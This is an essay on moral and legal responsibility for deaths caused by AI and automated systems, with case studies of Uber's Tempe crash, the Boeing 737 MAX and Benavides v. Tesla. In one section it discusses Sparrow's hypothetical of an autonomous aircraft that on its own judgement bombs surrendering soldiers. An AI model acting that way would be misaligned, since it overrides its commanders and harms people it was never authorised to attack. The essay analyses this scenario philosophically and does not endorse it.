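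This comparison can count against a system that is safer overall. Suppose the tool makes one fatal error per 1,000 patients and doctors make 1.5, but on different patients. Each death the tool causes is then one that most doctors would have avoided, while the patients it saves never appear in an investigation.

### People who approve wrong advice

Some of the doctor's part in the death may be attributable to the tool, if seeing the wrong dose on the screen made the doctor more likely to choose it. Experiments can measure this effect. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, describes a method in which people first give their own answer, then see the system's wrong one, and researchers count how many drop a correct answer. This separates the influence of the advice from mistakes people would have made anyway.

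Experiments on how well people check automated advice have produced quite varied results. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises older experiments in which people using an automated flight aid cross-checked less and followed recommendations they would not have made themselves, and in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing an AI's wrong answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions for labelling data. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort, and those with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer.

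*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public, found much less over-reliance on AI. One group followed wrong AI advice 9.0% of the time and the other 3.9%, and both more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. The experiment did not test whether people overlook a problem when the system gives no warning, which may be the more dangerous error in a hospital. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a person who approved a wrong output was simply following the machine.

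An investigator would therefore need an experiment with the same kind of staff and the same screen. Suppose doctors who see the tool's fatal dose approve it 60% of the time, while doctors without the tool choose such a dose 5% of the time. The relative risk is 12, so by the formula for probability of causation, at least about 92% of the approved fatal doses are due to the tool's advice. The experiment would also show that the approval step stops only 40% of the tool's fatal doses. If most doctors make the same mistake in that position, it is hard to put most of the blame on one of them, and easier to put it on whoever relied on the approval step to keep patients safe.

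Staff may also agree with a system for reasons other than trust. Hoffmann's example is NarxCare, an American tool that scores patients' risk of opioid misuse. Many states require doctors to consult it before prescribing certain drugs, and in some states the police can see the data without a warrant. Doctors who fear losing their licences rely heavily on the scores, even though the supplier describes them as advice.

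Making people decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to research cited in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), but people prefer and trust designs that do not require this. The method also helps with attribution, because it leaves a record of what the person would have done without the system.

### Where in the chain the fault lies

Hoffmann uses the term "chain of harm" for the events between an AI system's deployment and the harm. The study used more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database to derive six ways in which harm arises. The last column of the table adds the evidence that seems most likely to reveal each one.

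| How the harm arises | Where the fault or intent lies | Evidence likely to reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Developer and user both intend harm | Design documents and orders |
| Misuse | User | Logs of what the user asked for |
| Attack on the system | Outside attacker | Security records |
| AI failure | System's output, and often its testing | Replay of the same input |
| Failure of human oversight | Reviewer, or the design of the review | Timing logs and experiments with reviewers |
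| Integration harm | Use of a working system in an unsuitable setting | Statistics from before and after deployment |

Hoffmann then classified a random sample of 200 incidents. AI failures were the most common type, with 89 incidents, and some incidents fell into more than one category. In 48 cases, the available information did not show whether someone had misused an ordinary system or built one to do harm. These cases suggest that outsiders often cannot tell a developer's wrongdoing from a user's, even when the harm was clearly deliberate. The figures do not measure what share of deaths each type causes.

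Counting decisions can reveal failures of oversight that no single case shows. To catch cheats in an English test for British visas, a testing company used software that listened for the same voice on several recordings. Two employees had to agree before the company declared a result invalid. Over three years, the software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious, and the reviewers still declared more than half of those invalid. Britain cancelled thousands of visas. Any one decision might have looked reasonable, but anyone who counted them would have seen that the software was almost certainly wrong.

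Integration harm is the hardest to trace to anyone. Chicago's police introduced a system that detects gunfire by sound, and within six years it was sending officers out about 70 times a day. Officers then took longer to reach ordinary emergency calls. If someone died while waiting, the detector's log might contain only correct alerts, and a replay would find no error. Only a comparison of response times before and after the system arrived would connect the detector to the death, and it could not show whether the caller would have lived if officers had come sooner.

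## Can an AI system itself be morally responsible?

An AI system can cause a death, but no narrow system in use today can convincingly be blamed for one. Philosophers disagree mainly about who, if anyone, is to blame instead. Some conclude that the people who built or used the system are to blame, and others that for some deaths nobody is.

Calling someone responsible for a harm can mean that they caused it, that they deserve blame for it, or that they have to answer for it by paying compensation or going to prison. *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (Danaher, 2016) separates these claims. All three are true of a drunk driver who hits a pedestrian. A dosing tool that proposes a fatal dose is a cause of the death, and its developer may have to compensate the family even if nobody did anything wrong, but neither fact shows that anyone deserves blame.

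### What blame requires

An agent is usually considered blameworthy only if it can judge whether its choices are right or wrong and act on that judgement, has reasonable access to the information it needs, and controls which option it takes (List 2021, *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*). A toddler cannot yet make that judgement, and a doctor lacks the necessary information if the laboratory sends another patient's kidney results by mistake.

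The dosing tool may have the right information, and in a limited sense it selects the dose. But it cannot consider whether giving a dose is morally wrong, and nobody could change its output by telling it that the patient has a right to live.

Language models are a harder case. List calls an agent "conversable" if people can challenge it with moral reasons, and thought in 2021 that existing AI systems did not qualify as moral agents. A current language model can discuss whether a dose it recommended is wrong and withdraw the recommendation after an objection. This is weak evidence of moral agency, though, because the model's explanation may not describe what produced its answer, and the model may also accept a bad objection.

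### Machines that keep learning

A responsibility gap is a harm for which somebody seems to deserve blame, although no person meets the conditions for it. The term comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which starts with ordinary objects such as a candle. If a candle burns down a house during normal use, the owner is responsible, because the owner knows how a candle normally behaves and so controls what happens as long as it behaves that way. The manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

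The argument that learning machines break this arrangement has five steps:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires being able to predict it.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules while it works, partly by trial and error, so some mistakes are unavoidable.
3. The manufacturer cannot predict a particular mistake, and the operator often cannot supervise the machine, because it works too fast or has more information.
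4. Neither of them is therefore responsible for that mistake.
5. Society will not give up these machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

Matthias gives the example of a lift system in an office tower that adapts to the traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have known this would happen.

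But the manufacturer could have known that some people would sometimes wait too long. Matthias seems too quick to dismiss such statistical knowledge on the ground that it does not guarantee that a particular lift will work. A hospital that knows its tool gives one patient in 1,000 a fatal dose knows enough to decide whether to use it, even without knowing who will die. Matthias also allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without a proper warning, which already closes part of the responsibility gap.

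The second step does not fit every AI system either. Some driving software changes only when the company sends an update. It follows the same rules between updates, and the company can test it before release. Engineers may not be able to read those rules in the software, but they can measure how often it fails. The argument is strongest for a system that keeps learning from patients or traffic after its last test.

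### Weapons that choose their targets

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines that an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI may have calculated, for instance, that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime.

The argument begins with a principle of just war, that someone must be able to answer for the deaths. Respect for the enemy requires at least this much, and without it nobody could enforce the rules of war. A weapon that typically leaves nobody to answer is therefore immoral to use. Sparrow then rules out each candidate:

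- The programmers may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong people. If it learns and makes its own choices, blaming them is like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
- The commander resembles an artillery officer, who answers for shells that miss. But a shell does not choose where to land, and a commander who answers for the weapon's own choice may suffer an unfair punishment.
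- The machine could deserve blame only if people could punish it, which requires that it can suffer. Its suffering would have to matter so much that we would owe it compensation for punishing it by mistake.

Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make choices that their commanders do not fully control but are too young to bear the blame. The comparison can also support holding the people who deploy the weapons responsible. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting children and using them in combat. The court did not need to find that Lubanga controlled what each child did, because sending them to fight was itself a crime.

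The argument also covers fewer weapons than the paper's title suggests. Sparrow accepts that existing weapons are still like artillery, so his argument does not excuse commanders who approve targets from Maven or Lavender. A weaker version does apply to them. If a fighter pilot relies on software to label aircraft as friend or foe, and the label is wrong, the pilot's decision to fire depends on a judgement the pilot did not make. Requiring human approval therefore doesn't settle who is responsible for the information the human relied on.

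### Wanting someone to punish

Insurance, or a law that makes companies pay without proof of fault, can compensate victims when nobody is to blame, but it cannot satisfy people who want to see someone punished. Danaher calls this unmet desire a retribution gap. He expects it to grow because people who suffer harm look for a wrongdoer who deserves punishment, and robots will cause more of the harm but lack the mental states that deserving punishment requires. Their makers will often not deserve it either, since serious blame normally requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

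Psychological experiments provide evidence that people want retribution. People punish those who break a group's rules, even at a loss to themselves. They also tend to match the punishment to how blameworthy the person was, even if they say they favour deterrence.

Danaher concedes that a strict believer in retribution need not see a moral gap here, because nobody who deserves punishment has escaped it. The danger is that people may pick a scapegoat, or lose trust in the courts and seek revenge themselves. A company could also make its robots look more human so that the public blames the robots. But the gap might also lead people to care less about punishment and more about preventing the next accident.

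How often a retribution gap would appear depends mostly on how often the makers are blameless. In the hypothetical car case, the engineers had run the usual tests, so it is hard to call anyone reckless. A developer that never tested a dosing tool on kidney patients is a much more plausible target for retribution, even if nobody there intended harm.

### People who accept the risk

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, replies that a commander who cannot control which target a weapon attacks still controls whether it attacks anything. Himmelreich defines a person as controlling an outcome if it would happen with their order and would not happen without it, in all relevantly similar situations. A commander who sends out an autonomous drone therefore controls whether people face the risk of being bombed by it, but not whether it bombs a particular column of soldiers.

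A killer who uses a machine to kill one of two captives at random does not control which one dies, but is obviously responsible. A commander usually means well, so Himmelreich adds a case in which the leader of a mountain rescue sends rangers to an injured climber, and the climber and a ranger die. The leader has to explain the decision and perhaps apologise, but deserves blame only if it was reckless or negligent.

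This is a good reply to the claim that nobody has to answer for the deaths. It does not always identify somebody to blame, so Danaher could accept it and still expect a retribution gap. It is also awkward when outcomes depend on luck. Suppose two car companies release equally well-tested updates, and one update kills 100,000 people while the other kills nobody. If the companies are responsible only for the risks they took, they deserve the same blame. Most people would probably find that hard to accept, but blaming one company more means blaming it for bad luck.

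Himmelreich also counts a case as a responsibility gap only if a human who did the same thing would have been responsible. If a machine prescribes a fatal dose because the medical guideline was wrong, and a careful doctor would have prescribed the same dose, the death is an accident rather than a responsibility gap.

Other philosophers doubt that these gaps exist. According to *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), they think moral institutions are flexible enough to deal with new machines. Daniel Tigard has defended a version of this view, as have Sebastian Köhler and colleagues. The history of company law and workplace safety gives it some support, since societies have created new duties for new technologies before. But a duty created after a disaster doesn't make people blameworthy for failing to meet it beforehand.

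Sven Nyholm suggests treating the human and the machine as a team in which the human has authority, much as an officer commands a soldier. Himmelreich notes that Nyholm does not offer a complete theory. The idea works well where a person actually supervises the machine. Waymo's remote agents only advise the cars, so the managers who decide where the fleet drives and when to halt it are better candidates for the human in authority.

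### Signing in advance

If nobody is clearly responsible, someone could agree to take responsibility. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high enough standing accepts responsibility beforehand for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Maximilian Kiener has more recently defended the broader idea that people can choose to take on responsibility for AI.

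A promise like this can create a duty to explain, apologise and pay, but it is less clear that it can create guilt. If a minister promises to go to prison for any deaths a system causes, and the system then kills 100,000 people through a fault that nobody could have found, prison would still punish someone who did nothing wrong. An organisation could also abuse the arrangement by getting a junior employee to sign. A signature is worth more if the signer can inspect the system, refuse to release it and shut it down.

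*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) favors preventing responsibility gaps through design. It sets two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the facts and moral reasons that matter to the relevant people. The paper describes an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It gave good results until someone showed it a husky in the snow. A dosing tool that set doses by a patient's ward instead of their kidney function would fail in the same way.

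The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly blame them for its effects. That person need not act at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be too impaired to control the car, but is still responsible for deciding to drink before driving.

Current practice probably does not meet this standard. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list what a general would have to assess before using an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy, its ability to follow the law in that place, the chance that an enemy could take it over, and whether staff could switch it off in time. They do not think an official procedure guarantees that commanders can do this. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues that an AI system's log of the options it rejected gives investigators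 better evidence against a commander than human memory does. But the log cannot make up for a commander's lack of understanding when the weapon was used.

### Companies as a model

The best case for holding an AI system responsible is an analogy with companies, which are also not human. In 1987, almost 200 people died when the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank in the English Channel. An inquiry found a "disease of sloppiness" throughout the ferry company, but the courts did not hold any individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List argues that the company itself could have borne the rest of the responsibility because it could make decisions, consider moral reasons through its staff and procedures, and change its behaviour.

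List sees no reason why electronic hardware should rule this out for AI. But an AI system is responsible only if it meets the conditions for blame itself, and the lack of a person to blame is not enough. A hurricane can also cause deaths for which no person is to blame, but that does not make the hurricane guilty. List therefore proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes work only if the system meets those conditions or its legal representatives take over full responsibility. Assets or insurance would have to back either arrangement.

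The comparison between AI systems and companies is weakest on punishment. A company cannot suffer, but a fine costs its owners money and can lead its managers to behave differently. Fining a dosing tool does nothing unless its developer pays, and retraining the tool is a repair, not a punishment. Even with companies, people often want more than a fine. Danaher points out that after the 2008 financial crisis, the public called for individual bankers to go to prison.

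*Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* goes further, arguing that robots can never be responsible because engineered products cannot have the autonomy that responsibility requires. That argument may also rule out human responsibility, since nobody chooses their own genes or upbringing. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, makes a more practical objection to List, arguing that requiring AI to be a moral agent is too demanding when regulators have other ways to check its quality. Da Silva adds that transferring responsibility to representatives only applies existing rules for groups.

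### Legal personhood

A legal person can own property, make contracts and face lawsuits, whether or not it can deserve blame. In 2017 a European Parliament report asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" that would be responsible for the damage they cause. An expert group advising the Commission warned against the idea in 2019. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that no AI system has received legal personhood. When an airline's chatbot gave a customer false information about refunds, a Canadian tribunal refused to treat the chatbot as separate from the airline.

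AI systems could in principle be given legal personality. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) argues that a state could grant it in some form and that other states would probably recognise it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats personhood as a practical tool for cases in which an AI agent does harm and nobody can find its owner. Its model is maritime law, which lets people bring a claim against a ship itself.

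Narrow systems rarely create this problem, because it is clear who runs a driverless taxi fleet or a hospital. Granting these systems personhood could make matters worse. A developer might assign its dosing tool to a legal person with almost no money, and after 100,000 deaths the families would be suing a defendant that couldn't compensate them. *Operational Agency* (2026) calls AI personhood an "opaque" legal fiction and proposes a "permeable" one, which would let courts look through the system to the people behind it. That seems the better approach for the systems that could plausibly kill 100,000 people by accident.

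### Many hands

In 1980 the political scientist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. AI involves more people, including those who collect the data, train the model, sell it, approve it and act on its output.

*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) summarises a theorem by Braham and van Hees that shows how hard it is to avoid responsibility gaps. The theorem concerns groups that reach a decision by combining their members' judgements on several criteria, as a hiring committee might. If such a procedure leaves no gap and doesn't split responsibility so that different people answer for different parts of the result, then one person must determine the decision alone. A safety board that shares its decisions in this way must therefore accept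 either gaps or split responsibility. Giving one executive all the power would avoid both, but would also remove the colleagues who might catch the executive's mistakes.

With 100,000 deaths, the mismatch between harm and punishment becomes extreme. Suppose 5,000 people worked on the dosing tool, approved it or prescribed from it. Dividing the deaths equally would make each person responsible for 20, although most of them did nothing that would justify even one conviction. If each death carried a ten-year prison sentence, the sentences would total a million years. Blaming only the chief executive doesn't help either, because a life sentence is the same length for 100 deaths as for 100,000.

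The conditions for blame do not include the number of deaths, so a larger toll cannot make a machine or an innocent engineer culpable. But scale affects what people can foresee. Suppose a tool treats 100 million patients and independently makes a fatal error in one case per 1,000. The expected toll is 100,000, with a 95% chance that the actual number will be between about 99,400 and 100,600. A developer that knows the error rate cannot say that the total was unpredictable. It may still have a good defence if doctors would have made fatal errors in treating 150,000 of the same patients.

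A sudden fault in a fleet of cars is different, because its toll is either zero or enormous. Here the number of people a fault could kill affects how careful people have to be. Suppose each software update has a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a fault that kills 100,000 people, and another week of testing would halve that chance. The extra week would save five lives per update on average. In a fleet so small that the same fault would kill three people, it would save an average of 0.00015 lives. Skipping the test could be reasonable for the small fleet and reckless for the large one, even though the engineers, the software and the chance of a fault are the same.

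Thompson's answer to the problem of many hands was to keep judging individuals by what they did, rather than blame only the person at the top or everyone in the organisation equally. That approach fits these cases. Of the 5,000 people behind the dosing tool, a few may have seen the error rate or had the power to delay the release. An engineer who hid a bad test result deserves severe blame, but a nurse who could not have known about it deserves none. The penalties would still add up to far less than the harm, but that would not mean that a guilty person or AI system had escaped punishment.

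## Who has been blamed when automated systems killed people?

After a death involving automation, companies and the public often blame the driver or pilot first. How much blame the company later receives varies widely. In the three cases below, a safety driver was convicted of a crime while her employer was not charged, a manufacturer paid over a billion dollars but nobody went to prison, and a jury found a carmaker one-third responsible for a crash that its customer caused while reaching for his phone.

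### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

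The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" before classifying her as a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it often predicted that she would stay where she was. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

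The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. Avoiding the collision would have taken harder braking than Uber permitted, and in that situation the software waited one second before braking, in case of a false alarm, without alerting the driver. It sounded an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact, as it began to slow the car gently. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

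Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the centre console. She looked down again six seconds before impact and did not look up for five seconds. Phone records showed she was streaming a television show. Her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another, Newsday (2023) reported.

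The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It listed Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one, and it rarely reviewed the cabin videos that would have shown drivers looking away. It had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. Its standard system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the rest, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

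The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the crash "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). By then, the county attorney, Sheila Polk, had already found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber in a one-page letter, without explaining why (Polk, 2019). She also wanted an expert to work out what the driver could have seen, because the crash video probably didn't show the road as it really looked.

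Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in an Arizona law journal.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The software in the two 737 MAX crashes followed fixed rules and was not AI, but the case shows how blame shifted when the same fault killed people twice. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down when a sensor on the fuselage indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so if that sensor failed, it could keep pushing the nose down each time the pilots corrected it.

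This happened on Lion Air Flight 610 in Indonesia in October 2018, which killed 189 people, and on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, which killed 157. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew did not know it existed. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had encountered the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. After the first crash, Boeing reminded airlines of the procedure for cutting power to the motor that moves the tail. The Ethiopian pilots cut the power, but the plane was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand. They switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

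Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said in April 2019 that the pilots had not completely followed the procedures. The next month, Sam Graves, a senior Republican on the House transport committee, suggested that pilots trained in the United States would have coped. Indonesia's final report that October listed the crew's performance as one of nine contributing factors, along with the reliance on one sensor, the missing information in the manual and a badly calibrated sensor from a repair shop. In 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, still attributed the crashes to "pilots' unfamiliarity" with Boeing's changes to MCAS (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*). This description is accurate, but it starts with the pilots and leaves out why they were unfamiliar with the changes.

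In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, not with causing the deaths, alleging that two employees had misled the aviation regulator about MCAS. On the same day it filed an agreement to postpone the prosecution, in which Boeing admitted responsibility. The department had not consulted the victims' families because it wrongly believed that they had no rights as crime victims. Judge Reed O'Connor ruled that it had broken the law on victims' rights, but that he had no power to change the deal. Free Malaysia Today's *Crash victims’ families appeal US judge’s decision to dismiss Boeing criminal case* (2025) reports that he wrote in 2023 that Boeing's crime might properly be considered "the deadliest corporate crime in US history".

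In May 2024 the department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up a proper programme to prevent fraud. A year later the department signed a new deal not to prosecute. Boeing agreed to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for the families and safety measures (Fortune, 2025). O'Connor dismissed the case that November, although he thought the deal did not "secure the necessary accountability" (Insurance Journal, 2026). On 31 March 2026 the Fifth Circuit refused to intervene, and two weeks later the families asked the full court to review that decision (Chiem, 2026).

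Prosecutors tried one individual, Boeing's former chief technical pilot Mark Forkner, for fraud. A jury acquitted him in March 2022.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls the speed, but the driver must stay attentive. Autopilot's limit on that road was 45 mph, but McGee had pressed the accelerator and raised the speed to 62 mph. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

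The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a pre-trial ruling, records that both sides agreed the car had detected the stop sign, the Chevrolet and a pedestrian but gave no warning and did not brake. They disagreed about whether McGee's foot on the accelerator had disabled the automatic braking. McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking, and he accepted that watching the road was his job. He also said he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

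Tesla knew that this driver ignored warnings. In three months of ownership he had 23 "strikeouts", each of which shut off Autopilot because he was not paying attention. He often got around them by pulling over, putting the car in park and setting off again. He had already had one strikeout on the day of the crash, and one more warning chime would have triggered another. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his access.

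The road-safety regulator NHTSA had examined many other Autopilot crashes. It concluded that Tesla's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive, and that the name "Autopilot" could lead people to trust the system too much. Tesla recalled the cars to change the software, but still let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for.

In August 2025 a jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The plaintiffs mainly argued that Tesla should have kept Autopilot off such roads and monitored drivers better, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The jury put the victims' losses at about $129 million. Tesla's share was $42.6 million ($19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo), according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).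 The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla therefore owes about 74% of the total award, although the jury found it only 33% responsible.

The victims were bystanders. Marquette University Law School notes that if the driver had sued instead, this division of fault would have left him with nothing in most states. Tesla could then have owed nothing for the same defect.

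Earlier juries had sided with Tesla. Fortune (2023) reported that in 2023 the company won a trial over a non-fatal crash in Los Angeles and then the first trial over a death. In the trial over the death, Tesla's lawyer argued that the car could have turned so sharply only if someone inside had moved the steering wheel.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the Benavides verdict in February 2026. Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby that supports Tesla in the case, lists the appeal as pending. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to overturn the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce the total Tesla owes from $243 million to about $170 million.

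Tesla argues that McGee was the sole cause. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other business groups add in *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane would sometimes brake for nothing and cause other crashes. This is a fair point about braking but a weaker answer to the complaint about monitoring. The car was already counting strikeouts, so a longer ban from Autopilot after the tenth or twentieth would not have needed new sensors. It is less clear whether a ban would have saved Benavides, because the plaintiffs' own experts accepted that McGee could have dropped his phone and crashed without Autopilot.

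### Blaming the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the operator of an automated system a "moral crumple zone" when that person takes the blame for a failure over which they had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In the same way, blaming the nearest human protects the technology and the company behind it.

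Elish's main examples are the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. On the Air France flight, ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the crew stalled the aircraft. Reports emphasised the pilots' mistakes. She argues that automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand, and then returned control to them in an emergency.

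This argument combines the claim that the operator gets most of the blame with the claim that the operator had little control. The two are worth testing separately.

The 737 MAX crashes are at first the best fit for the crumple zone pattern, in which human operators take the blame for an automated system's failure. The Lion Air pilots had minutes to diagnose MCAS, software that nobody had told them about, and Boeing's chief executive still pointed to pilots after the second crash. But the blame did not stay on the pilots. Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide within days of that crash, and Boeing had to redesign MCAS before it could fly again. Even if operators take the blame for only a few months, that still helps a company if it can keep selling the product in the meantime.

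Vasquez, the driver in the Tempe crash, was the only person convicted, much as Elish would predict. But she had more control than the Lion Air crew. She could have stopped the car by touching the brake, and the hazard was in view for several seconds. Her lawyer argued that with only one person in the car, a crash was "not a question of if but when". The record gives that argument some support. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. People watch a machine less carefully when it almost never fails. An employer that knows this and still relies on one person's attention shares the blame for the lapse, though that doesn't excuse streaming a television show. The NTSB's investigation reached much the same conclusion, but the criminal law held only the driver responsible.

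The argument fails in the Benavides case. McGee had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet, chose his own speed and had ignored dozens of warnings. The plaintiffs' expert agreed that in the last five seconds he was better placed than Tesla to prevent the crash. The jury assigned him most of the fault because he had most of the control, but it also blamed Tesla for making his inattention more likely, and Tesla owes most of the damages.

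A company is probably more likely to be held responsible when the victims' lawyers can obtain its records and challenge its design decisions before a jury. Uber's safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty, so no jury compared her share of the blame with the company's. In military cases such as the Minab school strike, outsiders may never see the records.

### What people say in experiments

Psychologists have tested how ordinary people, who make up juries, divide blame. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, by Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020), participants read about a car that kills a pedestrian while two drivers share control. One drives, and the other watches and can override the first. Either could be a person or the car's software.

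In some stories, only the driver or only the watcher made a mistake. For example, the car might be on a safe course until the watcher steers it into the pedestrian. Participants then blamed whoever had made the mistake, and it made little difference whether that was a human or a machine. In other stories, the driver made a mistake and the watcher failed to correct it. When one was human and the other a machine, participants blamed the machine less than they did when it was the only one at fault. Awad and colleagues warned that if juries judge in the same way, they will be too lenient on faulty driving software, and suggested that national safety rules might work better.

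The Tempe crash belongs to the second group because the software failed to recognise a pedestrian and the human failed to notice. By the plaintiffs' account, the Key Largo crash does too.

Niek Beckers and colleagues (2022) asked participants about crashes in partly automated cars whose drivers had to take over suddenly. Participants recognised that automation had made it harder for the driver to react, but they still held the driver mainly responsible. Overestimating human abilities therefore does not seem to explain this mistake. The experiment comes close to reproducing in a laboratory what Elish described.

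Other experiments found more blame for machines. Matija Franklin, Awad and David Lagnado (2021) compared an automated car with a human driver who made the same mistake. Participants blamed both less in harder situations, but blamed the car more than the driver at every level of difficulty. Peng Liu and Yong Du found a similar bias against automated systems and their creators when a person and a system shared control. This seems to conflict with Awad's earlier result, and the difference may come from how the stories participants read describe each side's mistake.

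People can blame an automated car's maker even when another driver causes the crash. In three experiments with about 5,000 people, Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) described accidents in which the automated car was not at fault. Participants held its maker more liable than a human driver or an ordinary carmaker in the same position. They paid more attention to the automated car and more readily imagined how it could have avoided the crash.

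The experiments suggest that people blame the machine less when a careless human is in the car, and that without one they judge it more harshly than they would judge a human driver. This gives a company a reason to keep a supervisor in its cars even if that person adds little safety. The evidence is clearly limited, because participants spent minutes on invented crashes with a single victim, while the jury in Miami heard weeks of evidence about a real one.

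### More deaths, or more crashes

People tend to assign more blame when more people die. Jennifer Robbennolt (2000) reviewed earlier experiments and found that people hold someone more responsible for the same act when its outcome is worse, although the effect was small. This does not predict whether the additional blame will go to the operator or the manufacturer. When similar accidents recur, people have more reason to consider causes beyond the operator.

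Suppose a new type of airliner has made 500,000 flights, and similar types have one fatal crash per five million flights. If the new type is equally safe, the expected number of crashes is 0.1. The chance of at least one is then about 10%, so a single crash can be explained as bad luck, and investigators could easily blame the crew. The chance of two or more is about 0.5%, so bad luck is a poor explanation after a second crash, especially one that looks like the first.

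The 737 MAX followed this pattern, with two crashes less than five months apart. After the first, the regulator's internal analysis estimated that the fleet would have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if the design wasn't fixed. The regulator still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software.

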